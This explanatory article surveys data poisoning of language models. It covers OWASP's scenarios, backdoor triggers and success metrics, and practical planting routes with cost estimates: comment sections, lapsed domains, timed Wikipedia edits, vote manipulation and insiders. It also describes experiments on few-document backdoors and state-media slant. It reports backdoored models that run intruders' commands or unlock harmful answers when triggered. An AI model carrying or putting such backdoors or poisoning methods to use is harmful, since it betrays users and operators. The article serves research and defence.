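# Data poisoning scenarios: false information, toxic outputs, falsified files and hidden backdoors

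## What data poisoning is and which attacks are feared

Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering data that an AI system learns from, to make the system behave as the attacker wants. The technique predates chatbots. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the first demonstration on a deep neural network to 2017, when researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in an image classifier's training pictures. This taught the classifier to misread signs that had a sticker.

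Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the problem bigger because they learn from far more text than anyone could check, most of it written by strangers. Security bodies now list poisoning among the main risks of these models. They worry about harms ranging from a chatbot that repeats a false claim to one that runs an intruder's commands on a company's computers.

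### Where outside data enters a model

The first and largest stage of building a language model is pretraining. Software processes a vast body of text, most of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the model better at predicting the next word. Nobody enters facts individually, so what the model can later state about a medicine or a company depends on what the text said about it and, roughly, how often.

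Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore try to contribute. The system card (the document a developer publishes alongside a model) for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists the training data as publicly available internet information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic removes duplicates and filters the material with classifiers. According to the training-data summary in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the web crawling for that sibling model took place between March 2024 and July 2026 and may have covered most forms of publicly available online data.

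Post-training then turns the pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that can act through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the order of the training stages for one fully open model. After pretraining and two further rounds of training on text, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers; then preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and finally reinforcement learning, in which training rewards good results.

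Researchers disagree about how exposed these later stages are. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume that post-training data is usually private and safe, and they let their attacker tamper only with pretraining text. By contrast, a survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), says that organisations typically rely on crowdsourced or open-source contributions for their example answers, and that malicious samples get in because these contributions are hard to vet. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, suggest that an adversary could infiltrate outside contractors, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of poisoning the web. Both sides are probably right about some organisations, since a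 leading laboratory and a small firm that downloads a free set of examples get their data from different places.

Training can continue after the developer releases a model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For example, a bank might use its customer letters, and a hospital might use its case notes. Fewer outsiders have access to these files than to the web, but anyone who can alter them can influence the model.

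### OWASP's five scenarios

A widely used list of feared attacks comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that ranks software risks. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* contains five example scenarios:

- An attacker biases the model's output by manipulating training data or by prompt injection, and so spreads misinformation.
- Toxic data gets through for lack of filtering, and the model produces harmful or biased text.
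- A malicious actor or a competitor writes falsified documents for the model to train on, and its answers repeat the falsehoods.
- An attacker uses prompt injection to slip misleading data past weak filters.
- An attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that waits for a particular signal. It could open the way to authentication bypass (getting past a login or identity check), data exfiltration (smuggling private data out) or hidden command execution (running programs on a machine without its owner's knowledge).

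OWASP describes each of these scenarios in a sentence or two, without estimating how likely it is or giving a case or experiment to support it. The entry ends with a reading list that includes research papers and a few well-known episodes, but OWASP does not match them to the scenarios.

The five scenarios also differ a good deal in what an attacker needs. A model may repeat a falsehood simply because it learned the false text. In the backdoor scenario, the hidden behaviour must also survive all later training, and the model must receive the signal that triggers it. Somebody must also have given the model control over a login, access to secrets or permission to run commands, because even a poisoned chatbot cannot delete a file if it can only write text.

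OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2026, this time drawing on records of real incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the changes, OWASP took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. Those incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest. Data and model poisoning fell from fourth place to fifth, and the entry now also covers the subversion of fine-tuning.

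That ranking is weak evidence of how often poisoning happens. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in software products, and a poisoned training set could do damage without anyone filing a report. Prompt injection kept first place in the new edition, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident record alone. The compilers attribute its low position on that record to defenders working hard against it.

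### What people confuse with poisoning

Two of OWASP's five scenarios mention prompt injection, which is a different attack from data poisoning. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something a trained model receives as input, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them without any change to its weights. Another OWASP guide treats the two attacks separately, covering poisoning in *Development-time threats* and prompt injection in *Input threats*. Injected instructions can also poison a model if a company stores conversations and later trains on them, which may be what OWASP had in mind in the 2025 entry.

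Poisoned retrieval is even easier to mistake for data poisoning. Many assistants look up documents when they answer, which is called retrieval, and some keep notes between sessions. A false document in either place changes the answers without changing the model. OWASP's 2025 definition blurs this distinction because it includes "embedding" data (text that software has converted into numerical vectors, often for searching) as well as training data. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 list has a separate category for weaknesses that let attackers poison retrieval results. LLM grooming, which means publishing masses of text so that chatbots will pick it up, can work through either training data or retrieval.

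An attacker who controls the model itself does not need to plant documents. Fendley and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for attacks that change nothing but the training data, which the victim then uses in their own training procedure. They use "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Editing the weights directly also counts as model poisoning. Model files can also carry ordinary malware, since some formats can run code as soon as a user loads the file. OWASP describes this danger as "beyond data poisoning".

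All of these attacks can have the same result. In an invented example, a parent asks a shop's AI assistant whether a certain child car seat is under recall, and the assistant wrongly says that it is not.

| Route | What the attacker did | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Published many pages denying the recall, which a crawler collected and the model learned from | Retraining or correcting the model; taking the pages down is not enough |
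| Prompt injection | Hid an instruction in a product page that the assistant opened while answering | Blocking the page and starting a new conversation |
| Poisoned retrieval or memory | Slipped a false safety notice into the shop's document store | Deleting the notice |
| Direct editing of weights | Altered a freely available model so that it denies the recall, then uploaded it under a trusted-looking name | Replacing the file with the genuine model |
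| Malware | Packed code into the model file that rewrites answers on their way to the screen | Removing the file and cleaning the computer |

The parent sees the same word each time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes the general point that such mechanisms can produce an identical result but require different forensic evidence and different remedies. A false answer from a chatbot is therefore not, on its own, a sign of poisoned training data. Asking again with retrieval and memory switched off narrows down the cause, but even then the model may be wrong without any attacker involved.

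### Backdoors as conditional rules

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, an image pattern or a whole situation; the payload is what the model does in response. Matsuoka writes this as a conditional rule, which in simplified form reads:

$$
p(a \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0 \end{cases}
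$$

Here $x$ is the model's full input (the conversation, retrieved documents and stored memory), $a$ is its output or action, and $T(x)$ equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is not. The model follows the malicious pattern $p_{\text{mal}}$ when the trigger is present and the normal pattern otherwise. The attacker wants the model to produce the payload reliably when $T(x) = 1$, to remain as useful as usual when $T(x) = 0$, and almost never to be triggered by accident.

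Triggers can look ordinary. Matsuoka's list includes a date, a combination of two or three technical terms, and the presence of a particular tool. Much poisoning has no special trigger. For example, a model that has learned a falsehood about a car seat will repeat it to anyone who asks about that seat.

Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted. In a slightly simplified version of the formula that Fendley and colleagues give:

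$$
\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(M(\tau(x_i))\big)
$$

The tester takes $N$ inputs $x_i$, inserts the trigger into each with the function $\tau$, runs the poisoned model $M$ on them, and scores each output with $F$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If 150 of 200 triggered prompts produce the payload, the success rate is 75%. For a payload such as abusive language, $F$ can also take values between 0 and 1, depending on how abusive the text is.

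Souly and colleagues applied the measure to a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Their attack success rate is the share of triggered outputs that switch. They also measured clean accuracy, the share of outputs without the trigger that stay in English, and near-trigger accuracy, the share that stay in English when the prompt contains a string similar to the trigger. These two measures are needed because a model that always answered in German would have a perfect attack success rate even though the trigger made no difference.

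Measured success rates also depend on how many tries the tester allows. Hu and colleagues run each prompt 32 times and, in their main results, count a success if the payload appears at least once. They reason that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times. This is defensible, but it raises the success rates a lot. If an attack worked in 5% of independent tries, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or about 81%.

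Two further measures describe how much poisoned data an attack uses and how well its effect lasts. The poison rate is the share of all training data that is poisoned, as distinct from the absolute number of poisoned documents. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor but made up only 0.00016% of the training text of their largest model. Persistence is the attack success rate measured after a later step, such as further training on clean data or an attempt to repair the model.

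### Why ordinary test scores stay the same

Developers check a new model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. These questions hardly ever contain the attacker's trigger, so $T(x) = 0$ and the benchmark measures only how the model behaves without it. The poisoned data is also usually too small a part of the training data to make the model worse at anything else.

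Good scores on ordinary tests are no evidence that a model is free of backdoors. Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without poison in 0.1% of the pretraining text. On five common benchmarks of reasoning and everyday knowledge, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%. On an ordinary set of command-line tasks, the poisoned models never produced the payload.

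Searching for the trigger is also hard, because a tester does not know whether to look for a rare string, a topic or a date. Matsuoka adds that there are many more combinations to test when the trigger depends on a tool, a retrieved page or several turns of conversation, and that testing a model in a chat window cannot establish how it will behave inside a different system. A planted falsehood can go undetected because general benchmarks contain no questions about that particular car seat.

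### Four grades of evidence

Claims about poisoning rest on very unequal support, and Matsuoka sorts it into four grades.

- **A, laboratory demonstration:** researchers deliberately build the attack and measure it under controlled conditions.
- **B, observation in a released system:** an unmodified public model, framework or package shows behaviour that matters for security, but nobody has established malice or how common the behaviour is.
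- **C, confirmed incident:** investigators have verified that a deployed file is malicious, or the attack has exposed real users' data or damaged a real system outside a laboratory.
- **D, hypothesis:** someone asserts a capability or a motive without an observation that others could reproduce.

OWASP's five scenarios are grade D based on the 2025 entry alone, but several get a higher grade when experiments and incidents are included.

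Matsuoka also rules out adding the grades together. Suppose a laboratory shows that planted pages can make a model deny a recall (grade A), and a customer then notices a released assistant denying a real one (grade B). Poisoning is then a reasonable suspicion but not a confirmed incident, because the assistant might have looked up a false page or made an ordinary mistake. Grade C would require someone to trace the answer back through the model's training to the planted pages.

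## How planted data reaches a model and how much of it is needed

Most poisoning experiments start with the poisoned data already in the training set. A real attacker first has to get it there, usually without knowing which pages a developer will collect or filter out. The difficulty depends on how much poisoned data is needed, and simple backdoors have turned out to need much less than researchers used to assume.

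### Pages and comments written for crawlers

The simplest route is to publish a page and wait for a crawler to copy it. The attacker needs only a website, but cannot control what happens afterwards. Attackers can also post in comment sections on other people's websites. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data.

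They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced those comments with test text in their own copies of the pages, because posting on live sites could have harmed real people. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters from Dolma 3, the open text collection behind the Olmo 3 model, removed far more. Only 28.8% of the pages passed rules about such things as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a check for English, and 47.1% of those passed a quality score, which leaves 5.5%. Multiplying the three stages gives:

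$$
P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013
$$

About one attempt in 750 would succeed, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues estimate the range at 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they think automated commenting software could manage.

This estimate could be too high or too low. Most attempts fail because the page has no comments, so an attacker who chose pages carefully would need fewer attempts. But some sites block automated posts in ways that don't show in a saved copy of the page, and a commercial laboratory may use a different crawler and stricter filters.

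The same method ruled out online adverts as a route, because their content does not appear in the plain text that crawlers extract. Graf and colleagues also found that when a developer has a model rewrite web text before training on it, the rewriting removes the signal from gibberish attacks but preserves about two-thirds of the planted false claims. False claims in ordinary prose may therefore be more likely to reach a model than strange strings of characters.

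### Expired domains and timed edits to Wikipedia

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, had earlier found two much more reliable ways to plant data. One used datasets of captioned images. Maintainers often published only a list of web addresses and captions because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so anyone who wanted to train on the images had to download them from those addresses. If a domain's owner doesn't renew it, someone else can buy it and change the images that people later download from it, although the captions stay the same.

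Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker spending less than $60 a year could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they examined. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M. They bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

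Researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. This made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. In a separate test, replacing the same number of images made a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

The other attack targeted Wikipedia and required only the ability to edit and good timing. Wikipedia bars crawlers from copying the live site and instead publishes regular snapshots, which many language models have trained on. At the time, the snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. A false statement added shortly before then would stay in the snapshot even if an editor soon deleted it from the live page.

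Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but about 32% of removals took more than an hour. The researchers made no edits themselves but used these timings to estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They did not account for limits on rapid editing or bans on abusive accounts, so the real number would have been lower. They also analysed 35 other language editions and found 22 easier to poison than the English one.

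Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the lapsed domains. Six datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that no longer match if a file has changed, and the most popular download tool can check them. But in one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore reject most of the remaining images, including harmless ones that a website had only resized. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared have no such hashes.

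The researchers proposed copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot by a day to include trusted editors' corrections. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness these fixes address. Neither fix helps a developer who crawls the open web, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with.

Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the domain trick. The only match was a domain speculator's site that returned adverts instead of images.

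### Fine-tuning sets, user votes and insiders

An attacker who targets fine-tuning needs to alter a dataset much smaller than those used for pretraining, or get contributions accepted into it. One way is to upload a poisoned dataset to a sharing site. This avoids having to get past a web crawler, but it works only if a company chooses that dataset.

Chatbot users can also influence post-training if the developer trains on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who controls only prompts and votes. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false replies. The random choice matters because an attacker cannot upvote a falsehood that the model never produces, and an upvote changes little if the model would have given that answer anyway.

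A few hundred such interactions taught a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) to make claims about an invented animal. Hillel and colleagues also used the method to plant false financial news and to make the model write less secure code. The model's general ability hardly changed.

The study's highest success rates assume an attacker with more access, who can put poisoned examples directly into the training data. When 10% of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of open-ended ones. One person's votes at a large chatbot service would be a far smaller share of the data, so the danger depends partly on whether the share matters.

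Data suppliers and insiders have the most control. A contractor who writes example answers can poison them, and an employee with access to the training files might alter any of those files. A dishonest maintainer can get around hash checks by publishing correct hashes for poisoned files. Carlini and colleagues assumed that maintainers were honest and suggested public logs of dataset contents as a further protection.

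An insider may also know when the model will see each example and can plan around that, which someone posting on the web cannot do. The timing affects how well the poison works. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model, poison spread evenly through the data worked best. The effect of poison concentrated at the start mostly wore off during the clean training that followed. Poison concentrated at the end failed if training was by then making only small adjustments to the weights.

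### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to express the amount of poison needed as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%, which for a large model means an enormous number of documents. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published what was then the largest test of whether the amount needed grows in proportion to the training data.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for matching the amount of text to the size of a model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to find out whether extra clean text would dilute the poison. They trained each of these eight combinations of model size and text with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and ran each version three times with different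 random settings, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Each poisoned document began with the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. They chose gibberish because they could measure it right after pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is harder to test at that stage, because a model with no safety training may give such answers without the trigger.

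They measured success with perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a piece of text is to the model. If the model gave the $i$-th of $N$ tokens the probability $p_i$, then:

$$
\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)
$$

If every token had a probability of one in 20, for example, the perplexity would be 20. Random text has higher perplexity than fluent text. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test excerpts with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse by that point.

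With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size. Charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the research, show that by the end of training these 250 documents had raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the larger ones. With 500 documents, the four sizes behaved much more alike. Extra clean text did not protect the larger models, and 250 is probably close to the minimum for this attack.

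The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, and the largest model learned from 260 billion tokens. The poison rate was therefore:

$$
\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%
$$

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens. If an attack had needed that percentage at every size, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents, and poisoning a training set of 15 trillion tokens would have taken more than 300,000.

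### Why a count might matter more than a percentage

To separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their percentage more directly, Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters on mixtures of clean and poisoned text, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Across these rates, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

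The researchers suggest a partial explanation. Training software feeds the model a batch of documents, adjusts the weights once, and moves on to the next batch. Learning a backdoor may require a certain number of these adjustments on batches that contain poison. If so, 250 poisoned documents scattered through the data would provide roughly 250 such adjustments, however many clean batches came in between. Packing many poisoned examples into each batch should then waste some of them, and the researchers found that it did.

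If the trigger is a string of characters that appears nowhere else in the training data, adding a billion clean web pages gives the model no examples of responding to it normally. Training on clean text does weaken a backdoor, but slowly. This reasoning applies less well to a false claim about a well-known subject, because other pages may contradict the claim.

Fine-tuning followed a similar pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and varied the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They fitted this formula to the results, where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the dataset:

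$$
\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}
$$

According to the formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in data adds only about four. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit almost as well, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed somewhat more poisoned examples, between 50 and 90, for the German-switching backdoor to pass 80% at all three dataset sizes they tried.

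In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a very simple classifier to find a mathematical reason why backdoor attacks are easy. They related the poison rate, $\pi$, to the strength of the trigger, $\alpha$, which is how far it shifts an input away from normal data. A successful attack needs $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$ if the classifier works with fixed features, but only $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$ if it can learn new features, as modern networks do. With learned features, an attacker who cuts the poison rate by a factor of 10,000 has to make the trigger 10 times stronger instead of 100 times, because the classifier learns to detect the trigger.

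They describe this as consistent with the 250-document result, but it does not fully explain that result because the poison rate still appears in both formulas. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, the attacker would not need a stronger trigger.

The percentage does seem to matter when the aim is to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the pretraining data and measured how well the models still predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law in the poison rate $\epsilon$:

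$$
\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}
$$

Here $C$ and $a$ are positive numbers that depend on the model and on how long it has trained. If clean data grows while the amount of poison stays the same, $\epsilon$ shrinks and so does the damage. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to plant a hidden rule, but spoiling a whole model takes an amount of poison that grows with the size of the web.

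### Limits of the result and later tests

Producing gibberish is one of the easier behaviors to teach a model. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws in code or get around safety training, and that nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for these backdoors. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that made agents run an intruder's commands. It still worked some of the time at a poison rate of 0.0005%, but it succeeded most often at 0.1%, or about 100 million tokens.

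Later experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but they do not support 250 as a universal number. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, with a hidden tool call as the payload. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as backdoored if the attack success rate was at least 90%. Whether a run was backdoored depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. When that number was close to the number needed, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with the same data and almost identical training scores had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

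*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust an existing model. With 23 poisoned examples, far fewer than 250, the success rate rose above 90%, while accuracy on clean tests stayed almost the same. The number needed evidently depends on the behaviour, the model and the training method. In one series of tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues found that altering the size of each adjustment to the weights changed the number needed from 20 to 90.

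*ToxScreen* (2026) compares several backdoors in models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and finds no consistent trend between a model's size and how easily it is poisoned. A backdoor that caused wrong classifications worked almost every time at 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and was strong at 70 billion, but it succeeded in only 2% to 15% of tests on Llama-3.1-8B. That model was among the easiest to backdoor into answering requests it should refuse. The largest of the 72 models in the main experiment had 13 billion parameters, so the experiment's result may not hold for the much larger models that leading companies sell.

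Backdoors may also disappear during post-training. Souly and colleagues tested this by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and for the model with 6.9 billion parameters the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. The test was fairly favourable to the defender, because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. Real safety training might also directly oppose a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but developers have no obvious reason to train against a payload they have not thought of. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work in which backdoors that produce gibberish survived post-training, and they call the overall evidence inconclusive.

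Planted opinions can fade too. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on text that favoured one brand over another. At a poison rate of 0.1%, this shifted the largest model's preferences by 19 percentage points, but less than 3 points of that shift remained after supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers put the documents into the training data of all 72 models themselves, so the experiments did not test whether an outsider could have done so. Anthropic considers getting documents into the data the attacker's main difficulty, and argues that the finding is therefore of limited use to attackers. Anyone who could guarantee that a single page would be included could already have made that page longer. Graf and colleagues estimate that placing 250 documents through comments would take roughly 190,000 attempts, so writing them is trivial by comparison.

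### Poisoning as a protest

In January 2026, a group of AI industry workers publicly launched Poison Fountain, a data poisoning project meant to weaken AI models and draw attention to their vulnerability. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), the project asks website owners to link to specially prepared pages of incorrect or harmful information, which AI companies' crawlers then collect automatically. Because the owners control their own sites, nobody has to break into a site or buy a lapsed domain.

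In 2025, the internet company Cloudflare began offering its customers decoy pages to use against unauthorised crawlers. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) describes them as a maze of realistic but irrelevant pages generated by AI. They are intended to waste the crawler's computing resources, whereas Poison Fountain is intended to make the model learn from what the crawler collects.

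No one has published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on any model. One commenter in an online forum thread titled *Poison Fountain* doubted that it would do much, because many recent improvements come from reinforcement learning and from how models process requests, and neither depends on newly crawled web pages. The commenter conceded that it could matter to a developer who wants to keep the underlying pretrained model up to date.

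The research on quantity also suggests that Poison Fountain will struggle to make models worse in general. The 250-document result concerns a single rule that every poisoned document repeats. Assorted errors have no such rule in common, so their effect should depend more on how much of the training data they make up, as in the experiments by Halder and colleagues. The project's pages would also have to get past filters, and because the campaign was announced publicly, developers have a chance to find and exclude them. The project could still do harm on a narrow subject if many of its pages repeated the same falsehood and few other pages discussed that subject.

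## What slanted text in training data does to a model's answers

Slanted text can affect every answer on its subject, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. If most of what a model has learned about a government or a product is favourable, its answers will tend to be favourable. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this effect through six studies of government-controlled news, most of them about China. Other researchers have deliberately planted single false beliefs to learn how much text that takes and whether the beliefs last.

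### How one-sided text becomes a one-sided answer

Suppose, in a much simplified case, that $f$ of a model's training documents describe a country's elections as fair, $c$ describe them as rigged, and the model repeats the two views in proportion. Then:

$$
P(\text{favourable answer}) = \frac{f}{f + c}
$$

Suppose the probability that a model answers favourably about a government equals the share of favourable documents in its training data on that subject. With 100 favourable and 100 critical documents, the probability is 50%. The government can raise it to 83% by publishing 400 more favourable documents (500/600) or by deleting 80 critical ones (100/120). Censorship can therefore bias a model as much as propaganda can, and it leaves no suspicious documents to find. Real models don't follow these proportions exactly, because wording, training order and post-training also affect their answers.

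Waight and colleagues use the term "laundering" for the way a claim loses its source when a model learns and repeats it. Training adjusts the same weights whether the text came from a ministry, a newspaper or a forum, and it keeps no record of which page changed which weight. The assistant then states what it learned in the same even tone as any other answer. Chatbot users therefore lack the warning that readers of a party newspaper get from knowing who publishes it.

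### Chinese state media in the training data

The researchers compared two collections of what they call state-coordinated media with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl. One collection held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to scripts from the central government, and the other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The researchers counted two documents as a match when they shared enough five-word sequences. Human checkers judged that in at least 85% of the pairs just above this threshold, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source.

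About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather it was close to the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues point out that this is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That ratio slightly overstates the difference, because it compares copied passages found anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When they searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

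Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other pages, so a developer who blocked every official Chinese outlet would still collect most of this text.

Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers tested those models indirectly. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it closely reproduced the other ten. The Claude and GPT models they tested did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models had learned from such text, but it does not show that the text changed the views they express.

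### What extra training on scripted news did

To test for an effect on answers, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 examples of one kind of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general web pages without state-coordinated passages. They then trained every version to follow instructions, using the same English examples, and asked each one 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a version without the extra Chinese text.

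After retraining on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave a more favourable answer in Chinese than the original model almost 80% of the time. If the extra training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. It compares the two models' answers and doesn't measure how many praised the government. The other two kinds of text also raised the figure above 50%, but by less, so some of the shift came from Chinese-language text in general and scripted news added to it.

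Some answers reversed. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. The version trained on 64,000 pieces of scripted news called China a democratic country, while the version trained on general web pages still called it autocratic.

The slant also spread to languages that were not in the extra training data. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. In that order, they share fewer and fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text. A model uses the same weights for a token in any language, which probably explains part of the spread. English answers also shifted, but less.

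This is the only one of the six studies that shows cause, because the researchers changed the training text and kept everything else the same. Its design also made a large effect more likely. The model had seen little other Chinese text, and it was trained on the scripted news last, when new text tends to outweigh old. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers in Good Authority, advises caution because of this training order. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the instruction examples into Chinese, which suggests that post-training in the affected language can partly offset a slant. Repeating the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the same overall pattern.

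### The same question in two languages

If state media has slanted commercial models too, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers to hide the original language, and had nine research assistants pick the more favourable one. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language version 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

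With an AI model as the judge, the figures for China were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The larger models were more slanted by this measure. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, which is hard to explain just by people writing warmly about their own country.

A further study used real people's questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese, so the pattern does not depend on questions that researchers invented.

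These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they cannot show that state media is the reason, because Chinese-language text differs from English text in many other ways. Chinese authors might write more favourably about China even without a state script, and the general web pages in the Llama experiment did make answers more favourable.

The last study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers about its rulers were in its own language compared with English. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or a slight one in the opposite direction. Questions about the United States and China in the same languages did not show the same trend, so the pattern is not explained by these languages producing kinder answers about every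 government.

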